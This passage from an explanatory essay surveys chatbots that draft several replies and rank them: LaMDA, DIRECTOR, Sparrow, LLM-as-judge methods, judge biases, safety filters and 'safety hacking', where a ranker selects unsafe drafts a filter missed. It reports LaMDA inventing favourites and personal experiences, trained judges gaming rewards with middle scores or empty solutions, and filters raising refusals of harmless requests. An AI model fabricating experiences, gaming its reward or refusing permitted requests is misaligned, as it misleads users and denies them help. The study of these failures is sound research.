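Arithmetic also can't show whether the 27-point rise in specificity came from better rating or better writing. If half of the original model's drafts were specific and the drafts were independent, a batch of 16 would almost always include a specific one, so better rating alone could have produced the whole rise. But training on 800,000 specific replies could also have produced much of it. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the new rating method, because the old method, ranking by probability, tends to favour generic replies.

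The share of unsafe replies fell from 12.0% to 5.4%, but it is just as hard to tell how much of that drop came from the filter catching them and how much from the model writing fewer. LaMDA is good evidence that a model can learn useful ratings and that the combined system works, but it provides little evidence of how much a chatbot would gain from self-ranking alone.

### What the ratings reward

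The model learns to predict the raters' answers, so its ratings also leave out whatever the raters were not asked about. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022) gives the example "What is your favorite island in the world?" Raters approve of a reply that picks Hawaii because it is sensible and specific, even though LaMDA has never been to an island and has no favourite. "I don't know" is sensible but not specific, so it ranks lower.

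In a conversation with Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who likens the judging step to an audience inside the model, LaMDA picked the island of Crete. When he asked whether it preferred "Lambda Island", it stuck with Crete, saying it was bigger and more interesting, and mentioned the Palace of Knossos. He calls this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of indifference to the truth. He thinks the raters' criteria call for it, since they require the model to be specific without giving it anything to be specific about.

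The raters had little reason to object to a claim such as having a favourite island, since their instructions describe chats between "A" and "B" without mentioning that B is a chatbot. The fact-checking didn't catch such claims either. Thoppilan and colleagues exempted statements about an improvised persona, such as having baked three cakes last week, because no outside source could confirm them.

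Safety training also didn't stop LaMDA from inventing personal experiences. When someone asked whether it had ever bullied anyone, the fine-tuned model described insulting a girl's hair in first grade and apologised to her by name. The chosen reply about the barking dog has the same flaw, because the chatbot has no dog.

Rewarding specificity can also favour false claims about the real world. Asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA drafted a reply saying that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is specific and fairly interesting, but Miró's career was nearly over when Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the 1970s. In a separate step for such cases, the model searched for sources and rewrote the draft to mention Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arrangement instead. Even with this step, known sources supported only 73.2% of the largest model's replies with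 claims about the outside world.

These problems come from the questions developers ask raters, so they could affect a separate judge just as much. Developers can fix some of them by changing the questions. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, from later in 2022, had a rule against claiming to have preferences, feelings or opinions. A judge trained on that rule should give the reply about Hawaii a lower rating.

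### Judging every token

LaMDA's judge has no influence on a candidate until the candidate is complete. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, built a model that writes and judges at the same time. Most of the network is shared, but it has two output layers. One gives the usual probability of each possible next token. The other estimates, for each of those tokens, the probability that the text would be acceptable with it added. The system multiplies the two:

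$$P(x_t) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\,P_{\text{class}}(x_t)^{\gamma}$$

Here $x_t$ is a possible next token, $P_{\text{LM}}$ is the language-model probability, $P_{\text{class}}$ is the probability of being acceptable, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the judge's score. Suppose the language model gives "idiot" a probability of 60% and "friend" 40%, and the judge scores them 0.1 and 0.9. With $\gamma = 1$, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so after normalizing, the probability of "friend" rises to 86%.

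Arora and colleagues tested Director, a model trained both to write and to rate replies, using toxic Wikipedia comments as the user's messages. A safety classifier accepted 90% of Director's replies, compared with 61% of an ordinary model's and 75% when a separate model reranked the ordinary model's candidates. Human raters found 107 of 150 Director replies safe, compared with 54 for the ordinary model. Director took 0.32 seconds per reply, and the ordinary model took 0.23.

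The comparison is weaker evidence against reranking than it appears, because the reranker chose among candidates from beam search, which are usually very similar. According to the appendix, it also used the same classifier that graded the final replies. If so, whenever the reranker's choice failed, the batch probably contained no acceptable candidate. A more varied batch might have closed much of the gap.

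Arora and colleagues also tested whether the writer and the judge should share weights. When they froze the language model and trained only the judge's output layer, the proportion of safe replies fell from 90% to 78%, so training the judge apparently has to change the shared part of the network too. In some experiments, this made Director slightly worse than the ordinary model at predicting text. Sharing may help the judge, though, since *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reports that models trained to check solutions did better when they were also trained to predict text.

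*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) compared Director with two methods that LaMDA had combined: reranking the candidates and training the reply-writing model on its top-ranked candidates. All three methods learned from users' feedback on whether a reply was satisfactory, and Director did best. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta expected to use the findings in the next release of its public chatbot.

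### What replaced this design

Developers soon moved from rating replies separately to comparing them, and began to use the judge mainly during training. An early example is Sparrow, a chatbot described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). People picked the best of several replies and also tried to make Sparrow break particular rules. The researchers used these data to train reward models, which then scored Sparrow's replies during reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring replies more likely.

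Sparrow's writer and judges all started from the same 70-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning changed only the last 16 layers, so they still shared the 64 frozen layers below. Like LaMDA, the rule judge learned to predict a rating token, in this case "Yes" or "No".

Sparrow also kept generate-and-rank. It drew eight candidates, half of them based on search results, and showed the one with the highest value of

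$$\frac{e^{R}}{e^{R}+e^{\bar R}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right)^{1/n}$$

where $R$ is the candidate's preference score, $\bar R$ is the average preference score, and $r_i$ is the predicted probability that the candidate follows rule $i$ out of $n$. Unlike LaMDA's rule, this has no safety threshold. If a candidate has only a 10% chance of following one of 23 rules and is certain to follow the rest, the second factor is still 0.90. A popular reply could therefore win even though it almost certainly breaks a rule.

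Glaese and colleagues tested reranking separately. People preferred the replies more often with reranking, whether the model had only a prompt, had been trained on good examples or had gone through reinforcement learning. This is better evidence for ranking than anything in the LaMDA paper, although some of the gain may come from choosing when to use search results. Combining reinforcement learning with reranking worked best overall, and people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

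*An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, describes training Gemini, Google's later chatbot, with a reward model based on human comparisons. Like LaMDA, Gemini still drafted several replies, checked each for safety and then ranked those that passed by quality. Google doesn't say whether the model that wrote the replies also ranked them. The overview lists replies that wrongly suggest personal opinions or feelings as a known limitation, so Gemini still had LaMDA's favourite-island problem.

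Researchers have since returned to joint training for models that solve mathematics and coding problems. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes a model that scores a solution by the probability of "Yes" when asked whether the solution is correct, a method close to LaMDA's. The paper notes that the same model could be trained both to write and to check solutions. *LaSeR* (2025) further reduces the computation needed for the judgement by training the model so that the probability of one chosen token, right after the end of a solution, indicates whether the solution is correct.

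*V1* (2026) trains one model both to write solutions and to compare them in pairs. With extra computation for selection, this gave gains of 7–9% over both ordinary reinforcement learning and joint training in which the model scores each solution separately. A program can often check such solutions and supply the training labels. It can't do this for conversational advice, such as what to do about a barking dog, so a chatbot's judge still depends on ratings from people or another model.

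## Prompting a model to judge its own candidates

LaMDA learned to rate replies using tens of thousands of human labels. A general chat model can judge replies without labels collected for the purpose, because it can already follow an instruction such as "Rate this reply from 1 to 10." Prompting doesn't require access to the weights, so it also works with models available only through a paid API.

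### Four ways to ask

In pointwise judging, the system asks the model about each candidate separately, usually for a numerical rating. It can also ask a yes/no question, such as "Is this a helpful reply?", and use the probability of "Yes" as the score, much as LaMDA did with its rating tokens. Both methods take $N$ model calls for $N$ candidates. The yes/no method gives finer scores, since two replies that score 0.83 and 0.86 might both be rated 8 out of 10, but it only works if the provider reveals token probabilities.

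In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two candidates and the model picks the better one. Comparing every pair among $N$ candidates takes $N(N-1)/2$ calls, or twice as many if each pair is judged in both orders. In listwise judging, the prompt contains all the candidates and the model picks the best one in a single call.

| Method | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score or yes/no question | 4 | 8 | 16 |
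| Every pair, one order | 6 | 28 | 120 |
| Every pair, both orders | 12 | 56 | 240 |
| Knockout tournament, one order | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Choice from the whole list | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Small changes in the wording of a judging prompt can change a model's verdicts a lot. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), several models judged the same 1,920 candidate programs under a strict and a lenient instruction. Llama-3.1-8B rejected too many programs under the strict instruction and accepted far too many under the lenient one. If a judge accepts nearly every candidate, its verdicts are of little use for ranking.

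### Turning comparisons into a winner

The simplest way to combine pairwise results is to count wins. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, had judges compare every pair of candidates, gave the winner of each comparison one point, and picked the one with the most points. They broke ties for first place at random.

Counting wins is unfair if some candidates have had easier opponents, which can happen when the system skips pairs to save calls. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each candidate a hidden quality $\theta$ and assuming that

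$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_a-\theta_b)}}$$

The system then finds the quality scores $\theta$ that make the observed results most likely. A candidate whose $\theta$ is one higher than its opponent's should win 73% of the time. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use a similar idea but update after every comparison. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that the final ratings therefore depend on the order of the comparisons.

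These methods assume that the judge's preferences fit on a single scale, but a judge could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, looked for such cycles when four models judged news summaries. They checked groups of three summaries for which the judge had picked the same winner of each pair whichever summary came first. At most 1.7% of these groups contained a cycle, but in every setting, fewer than half of all groups met that condition.

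### How much of the possible gain a judge recovers

Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measures how much judging improves the final choice. The main test used four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored every reply separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared GPT-5's choices with reference quality scores that came with the data.

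The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}}-Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}}-Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $Q$ is the average true quality of the replies that method chooses. In Landesberg's earlier example of a four-way tie, the replies have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice has an expected quality of 0.7425, so a perfect judge would gain 0.1575. A judge that ties all four replies recovers none of that gain. If the judge ties only the 0.90 and 0.70 replies for first place, the expected quality is 0.80 and recovery is 37%. If it always ranks the 0.70 reply above the 0.90 one, recovery is −27%, even though the rest of its ranking is correct.

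GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best of four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the reference scores among replies to the same prompt and 0.47 across the whole dataset, a level many developers might consider good enough. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so a judge can get much of its overall correlation just by telling easy prompts from hard ones.

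Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 gave two replies to the same prompt an identical score in about two thirds of comparisons, and the top score was tied for 99% of prompts. Landesberg blames coarse scoring, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different values. But four scores drawn at random from 20 equally likely values would tie for the top only about 10% of the time, so GPT-5 must also have given most replies to a prompt nearly the same score. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) reports that about half of pointwise judgements of code ended in ties on a five-point scale.

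Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare replies directly, using 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When GPT-5 had scored two replies equally but their reference scores differed, its direct comparison picked the reply with the higher reference score 78.5% of the time. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful reply.

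With four candidates, the advantage disappeared. In a smaller test that compared every pair, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% with pairwise judging and 26.2% with separate scores, over 100 prompts. GPT-5 recovered 68.6% with pairwise judging and 79.8% with separate scores, over 40 prompts. Pairwise judging also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was nearly four times its figure in the main test, so these small tests are a poor guide to how well a judge would do elsewhere, but they suggest that pairwise judging isn't automatically better for chat. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms* reports a similar result for academic papers, with the advantage of comparisons coming from the position of the scores on the scale, not from a better ordering.

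Another way to break ties is to score each reply several times and average the results. In a 500-prompt pilot, five scores per reply cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two replies, and only when they were close, reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

None of this quite tests a model judging its own replies. Three of the four replies in the main test came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them written under different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. When Landesberg tried five judges on 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4%. Llama-3.3-70B, which had written most of the replies, recovered 18.6%, the lowest of the five, but this may be because it was a weaker judge in general rather than because it was judging its own replies.

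An appendix reports a pilot closer to a real chatbot, in which all four candidates were samples from Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. Recovery was 2.2%, and the judge picked the best reply 27.4% of the time. The pilot used only 24 prompts, so the true recovery could easily be much higher, or negative.

### A model that compares its own solutions

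*V1* tests self-judging in the strict sense, on programming and mathematics. A model writes up to 16 solutions and then compares them in a tournament based on the Swiss system used in chess. The first comparisons ensure that every solution meets a minimum number of opponents. Later ones match solutions with similar records, because comparing a clear leader with a clear loser provides little new information. The tournament takes between $N$ and $3N$ comparisons for $N$ solutions, so at most 48 for 16 solutions, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

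In each comparison, the model rates both solutions from 1 to 10, and lopsided results count more. Solution $i$ gets the score

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win against solution $j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum so that close results still count. A solution that wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 6 to 7 scores 0.86, whereas counting wins equally would give it 0.5.

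With 16 solutions per problem, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on a set of programming contest problems was 66.1% when it scored the solutions separately and 73.3% when it compared them. On one set of mathematics problems, comparison was 10 points more accurate than separate scoring. Selection helped most on hard problems. In the hardest group of one coding benchmark, a single solution was right 40.2% of the time, while the solution chosen by tournament was right 63.9% of the time.

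The method also worked on real software bugs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each of 300 bugs, then chose one after seeing only the bug report and the proposed changes, without running any code. Taking the first fix solved 26.3% of the bugs, taking the fix that scored highest when each was rated separately solved 28.3%, and taking the tournament winner solved 33.3%.

When the model scored its 16 solutions to one programming problem separately, it gave 12 of them 10 out of 10 and chose one that was too slow for large inputs. When it compared the solutions directly, it chose a faster one that was correct.

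The researchers trained one model both to write and to compare solutions, and rewarded a rating only if it was close to the correct end of the scale. Without this rule, the model learned to give everything a safe middle score. They also required at least one correct solution in each training pair, because otherwise the model could earn easy rewards by writing empty solutions and rejecting them. Learning to compare solutions also made the model better at writing them. On three coding benchmarks, its single-draft accuracy was 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

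### Is judging easier than writing?

Self-judging can only help if a model can recognise a better reply than the one it would otherwise have shown. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes the greater ease of checking than generating as a recurring finding. This is clearly true for some problems, such as finding a route that visits every city on a map exactly once and returns to the start, which can be very hard even though anyone can check a proposed route. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this example and proves that a language model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones without getting much better at producing right ones.

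Choosing among a model's own samples is a different task because the samples are often similar. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had 14 models pick the best of their own answers from a list and compared the result with a random pick. They found no statistically reliable gain in 54 of 56 tests. Llama-2 70B Chat's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 42.5% to 36.6%. On MT-Bench, a set of chat requests for which GPT-4 scored the replies out of 10, scores fell by 0.06 on average.

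These models are old, and the lack of a reliable gain doesn't rule out a gain. The strongest models improved slightly on nearly every task. Llama-3 70B Instruct went from 8.60 to 8.79 on the chat requests, and GPT-4-turbo went from 93.6% to 94.3% on school mathematics, where it had little room to improve. Models also chose much better when the researchers replaced the wrong answers with obviously wrong ones. Landesberg likewise found that adding deliberately bad replies raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. Good chatbots write few obviously bad replies, so choosing among their replies is usually harder.

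More recent tests have focused on problems with definite answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. For each pairing of a writer and a judge, they calculated the verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers the judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the writer's answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its judge accepts 90% of the right answers. If the judge also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, 77% of the accepted answers are right, for a gain of 17 points. If it accepts 90% of the wrong ones, the gain is zero, even though it still accepts most of the right answers.

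Self-judging helped less than using another model as the judge, and it barely helped the Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their answers while writing them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

*V1*, however, found clear gains from pairwise self-judging with small Qwen3 models. The most likely reason for the different result is that Lu and colleagues showed the judge one answer at a time and asked whether it was correct. If two solutions to a mathematics problem give different answers, at least one must be wrong, and the point where they diverge is a good place to look for the mistake. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) also reports that comparing candidates helps a model locate errors, and that self-checking improves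 with more computation.

Training can also help. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters that was trained to choose from a list of solutions consistently beat majority voting, with larger gains in mathematics than in code. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models only to check their own solutions improved their problem-solving about as much as training them to solve problems.

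Self-judging looks less promising for factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which Qwen-2 models were no better at checking answers than at giving them. This isn't surprising, because a model that hasn't learned when a treaty was signed can do little to check the date in its own reply.

The value of a judge also depends on what the system would have shown without one. Recovery uses a random candidate as its baseline, but Zhou and colleagues used the greedy reply, which was better on average than a random sample. They tested ten models trained as judges, which chose from the greedy reply and nine samples. The best judge closed only about 18% of the gap between the greedy reply and a perfect choice, and four of the ten did worse than always showing the greedy reply. Judges helped most with mathematics and instruction-following, and none reliably helped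 with code. The coding gains in *V1* may therefore depend on newer models or its tournament.

Self-judging is much better supported for mathematics and code than for open conversation, where there is little evidence either way. The MT-Bench results and Landesberg's same-model pilot both used a stronger model as the reference, so they measure agreement with that model, not with users. They found small gains at best.

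### Order, length and format

A judge's bias changes which reply it chooses only if the bias affects some candidates' scores more than others. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. A chatbot's candidates are normally all in the user's language, so this bias would lower all their scores without changing the ranking much. A judge's preference for its own text may also partly cancel out when the judge wrote every candidate. Biases related to order, length and format are more of a problem because these features differ between candidates.

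Zarei and colleagues measured order bias with summaries of 200 science articles, keeping the summaries to about the same length. The judges compared each pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. In 24% to 53% of pairs, they chose the same position both times, so their choice of summary changed when the order was reversed.

The favoured position was usually the one next to the article. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first for 52% of pairs, even when their order was swapped, and whichever came second for only 1%. With the article below them, those figures were 7% and 26%. A developer therefore can't fix the bias just by learning which position a model prefers, because a different prompt layout can reverse the preference.

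The usual correction is to ask in both orders and count a win only if the answers agree. Letting the judge call the two equal made verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings when used alone, but it worked better when the judge also wrote an analysis of the summaries before its verdict. When the judges rated specific qualities such as coherence, this combination cut disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. However, the judges then called the summaries equal in both orders in over half of comparisons, and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. Consistent ties are much less helpful to a chatbot that has to choose one reply. The study also had no human ratings, so the more consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate.

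Ranking a whole list has the same problem. In *Recovered in Translation*, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) found that judges favoured translations that appeared earlier, even ones with obvious errors. Their method repeats the ranking, rotating the candidates until each has appeared in every position. For $N$ candidates, this takes $N$ calls instead of one, which is still fewer than comparing every pair when $N > 3$.

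Length bias was also strong in Zarei and colleagues' tests. Before they controlled length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, even though the winners were only 13 to 14 words longer on average. Asking for a particular word count often didn't work, so they had a program count the words and send each summary back for revision until it was close to the target. The longer summary's share of wins then fell to 57%.

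Longer summaries may sometimes deserve to win because they contain more information. To separate length from content, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared terse answers with versions that stated the same facts but added empty, authoritative-sounding elaboration. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version every time, and it also always preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. It marked down obvious padding, though, so it wasn't simply favoring longer answers.

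The bias toward elaborate answers was much weaker in stronger models. When judges had to find the five fully correct answers among 30, GPT-4o-mini found 56% of them, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found all of them. Showing the answers in both orders didn't help the biased judges, because changing the order doesn't change how elaborate an answer is.

A common correction adds the bias to the Bradley–Terry model:

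$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a-\theta_b+c(x_a-x_b)+\kappa\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as before, $x$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, $c$ is the judge's bias toward elaboration, and $\kappa$ is its bias toward the first position. Xu and colleagues show that comparisons alone can't determine $c$. If the quality of every elaborate answer were one point higher and $c$ one point lower, all the probabilities would be the same. The judge's choices would therefore look identical whether it was biased toward elaboration or the elaborate answers were better. Comparisons can determine $\kappa$, because the same two answers can appear in both orders.

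Correcting for length can therefore make a judge worse. In the test with empty elaboration, the correction raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 56% to 76%. But on a set of real summaries, where people tended to rate longer ones higher, it lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. Developers can check a correction against a few trusted human comparisons before using it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ten or more comparisons were enough to avoid every harmful correction, but they also made the system miss many useful ones.

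## Filtering candidates for safety

A system that always shows its best-scoring draft will show a harmful one if every draft is harmful or if a harmful draft scores highest. Google therefore gave its chatbots a safety filter as well as a ranking. Adiwardana and colleagues mention that the full version of Meena had an extra classifier layer that removed potentially sensitive or toxic candidates. They don't say whether it shared weights with the chatbot, what threshold it used or how often it removed a candidate. LaMDA's filter used the same model that wrote the replies.

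### Thresholds and errors

A filter that removes candidates scoring below a safety threshold can err by letting an unsafe candidate through (a false acceptance) or by removing a safe one (a false rejection).

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 drafts, 20 of them unsafe. With a threshold of 0.80, the filter removes 15 unsafe drafts and 10 safe ones. With a threshold of 0.95, it removes 19 unsafe drafts and 80 safe ones. The stricter setting cuts the unsafe share of the remaining drafts from 0.5% to 0.1%, but it catches only four more unsafe drafts at the price of 70 more safe ones. (These numbers are invented.)

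Whether filtering is worth it depends on how bad each kind of error is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary messages a weight of 50, missed attack requests 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Ordinary messages got the highest weight because attack requests are rare, so even a low false alarm rate on ordinary messages would affect many users. The classifier they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary messages and 6.7% of harmless security questions, and missed 8.6% of short attack requests.

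Those figures are for users' messages, where a false alarm can block the whole exchange. In generate-and-rank, if the filter wrongly rejects one draft of 16, the user at worst gets the next-best draft instead. A developer can therefore use a stricter threshold, provided the filter doesn't often reject all the drafts at once.

A single threshold also treats all harms alike. LaMDA's safety label covers every objective, so a 10% chance of a rude joke counts the same as a 10% chance of dangerous medical advice. *LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications* calls the single metric a key limitation because developers can't weight harms differently.

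### Why not add safety to the quality score?

The system could skip the filter and rank candidates by quality plus $w$ times predicted safety. In the earlier example of the barking dog, the reply about a sleeping pill had a quality score of 4.28 and a predicted safety of 0.30. The useful reply about the kitchen had 4.00 and 0.95, and "That sounds annoying" had 3.09 and 0.99. The useful reply ranks first for any $w$ between about 0.43 and 23, so a weighted score works here.

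It works less well if the useful reply isn't in the batch. The sleeping pill reply then beats "That sounds annoying" unless $w$ is above 1.7, and stopping a more appealing harmful reply would take an even higher weight. But if the weight is very high, tiny differences in predicted safety between two acceptable replies outweigh real differences in quality. When $w$ is above 23, "That sounds annoying" beats the useful reply because its predicted safety is four points higher.

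A filter rejects any candidate that fails the safety threshold, however high its quality. It can also reject the whole batch, whereas ranking by a weighted score of safety and quality always selects a candidate, even if every candidate is unsafe. But LaMDA's rule ignores differences in safety above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, a candidate with a predicted safety of 0.81 beats one at 0.99 if its quality score is slightly higher. A system can avoid this by filtering first and then giving safety a modest weight in the ranking.

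### When every draft fails

If the filter rejects all the candidates, the system abstains, which means that it returns nothing or a stock reply. This looks as if it should almost never happen. If the filter rejects each draft independently with probability $f$, it rejects all $N$ with probability

$$f^N$$

For $f = 0.5$ and $N = 16$, this is about 0.000015, or one turn in 65,000.

But $f$ varies between conversations, just as the chance of a good draft does. Suppose it is 0.1 in half of conversations and 0.9 in the other half. The average is still 0.5, but the chance of abstention is now

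$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)^{16}+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)^{16}\approx 0.093$$

That is about 9%, or 6,000 times the first estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the difficult half, where the system would need 44 drafts to get the chance of abstaining below 1%.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. In its experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, drafted 256 replies to each of 714 harmful requests, and the ShieldGemma filter screened them. With one draft per request, the system abstained 14.24% of the time. With 256 drafts, it still abstained on 1.26% of requests, or 9 of the 714. If rejections were independent, the chance of the filter rejecting all 256 drafts for a request would be about $10^{-217}$. The 256 drafts reduced abstention about as much as 2.2 independent drafts would have. Many of these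 abstentions were probably correct, since the requests were harmful, and ordinary users would trigger far fewer.

Drawing more drafts until one passes the filter is also risky, because the reply shown is most likely to be unsafe in difficult conversations, where safety matters most. Suppose 90% of the drafts in such a conversation are unsafe, and the filter wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe drafts and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones. Then 4.5% of all drafts are unsafe and pass, while 9% are safe and pass, so a third of the drafts that pass are unsafe. With the same filter in a conversation where 1% of drafts are unsafe, about one in 1,800 of the drafts that pass is unsafe.

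### The question about neutering puppies

Agüera y Arcas published an example of LaMDA abstaining. After they had discussed grim and depressing things, LaMDA suggested talking about puppies and kittens instead. He asked how these animals were not slaves. A few messages later, he asked whether it was right to neuter them, and LaMDA returned an empty reply. When he remarked that the question seemed to give it pause, LaMDA replied that it had to go and told him to stay happy.

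He says such blanks occur when the judging step rejects all of the twenty or so drafts, and calls the result "the AI equivalent of a blank stare". Vets answer this question every day, so LaMDA could probably have drafted something acceptable. Without the scores I can only guess at the cause, but the earlier talk of slavery is plausible, because it was part of the context for every draft. The abrupt goodbye also fits a wider pattern, since Cheng, Thoppilan and their co-authors list premature attempts to end conversations among LaMDA's faults.

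A stock reply such as "I'd rather not discuss that" tells the user that the system received the message, but little else. Meena was compared with a trivial bot that also gave stock replies, which were often sensible but never specific. A puppy owner whose harmless message is blocked gets the same reply as someone asking for help with a crime, and neither learns what the problem was.

The system could instead draw a second batch with an added instruction, such as to answer cautiously and stick to general information. This changes the context that all the drafts share, so it can help when drawing more drafts from the original prompt doesn't, but the user has to wait for another round.

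Current chatbots can also write their own refusals, which makes abstention rarer but can hide an overly strict filter. If 15 drafts answer a harmless question and one refuses, such a filter may remove all 15 answers and leave only the refusal. A developer who counts only abstentions won't notice, because the refusal passes the filter and counts as a reply.

Even a small increase in the refusal rate can affect many people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes separate safety classifiers for Anthropic's Claude, reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is 19 more refused conversations in the sample, and would be 38,000 more a day for a service with 10 million daily conversations.

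### Safety hacking

False acceptances matter more when a ranking follows the filter. Wachi and colleagues define safety hacking as selecting a reply that passes the learned filter but violates the true safety standard. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a system picks the highest-scoring draft from a set that includes unsafe drafts the filter wrongly accepted. Abstaining doesn't count as safety hacking because the system selects no reply.

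The filter lets some unsafe drafts through, and the ranker then picks them more often than random selection would. A better filter lets fewer through, but how often the ranker picks the unsafe drafts that remain depends on how it scores them.

What matters for large $N$ is the upper tail of the scores, meaning how often drafts of each kind get very high ones. Let $A$ be the safe drafts that pass the filter and $B$ the unsafe drafts that pass. For a score $s$, define

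$$\Psi_A(s)=P(\text{draft is in }A\text{ and scores above }s)$$

and define $\Psi_B(s)$ in the same way for $B$. In a batch of $N$ drafts, the expected number of safe, passing drafts that score above $s$ is $N\Psi_A(s)$. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 if there are cut-offs $s_N$ for which

$$N\Psi_A(s_N)\to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad N\Psi_B(s_N)\to\infty$$

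as $N$ grows. In other words, it must be possible to keep raising the bar so that the batch contains almost no safe drafts above it but more and more unsafe ones. The best unsafe draft then almost always beats the best safe draft.

The simplest case is the earlier example, in which one draft in a hundred has a flaw that always gets the top score. If the flaw makes the draft unsafe and the filter misses it too, the chance of showing such a draft is 63% at $N = 100$ and 99% at $N = 500$. Even a filter that is accurate on average can fail this way. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which the average errors of both the filter and the ranker are as small as desired, yet a large enough $N$ makes safety hacking nearly certain.

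A simulation illustrates the theorem. Each draft has a 39% chance of being safe and passing the filter, a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing, and a 60% chance of being rejected. The safe drafts that pass have a true quality of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The ranker's score is the true quality plus random error, which has a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe drafts and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

Of the replies the system shows, 2.3% are unsafe when it samples one draft and 99.96% are unsafe when it samples 8,192. The average true quality falls from about 0.79 to 0.20. This happens because a safe draft needs an error of six standard deviations to score above 2, while an unsafe draft needs only 1.8. Among 8,192 drafts, on average about three unsafe ones should pass the filter and score above 2, compared with about 0.000003 safe ones.

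The rise in safety hacking with more drafts depends on assuming that the ranker makes much larger errors on unsafe drafts than on safe ones. When Wachi and colleagues set the error to be the same for both, safety hacking fell to zero by $N = 32$. Picking at random from the drafts that passed the filter kept the rate near its starting point, so the ranking causes the rise, not the larger number of unsafe drafts.

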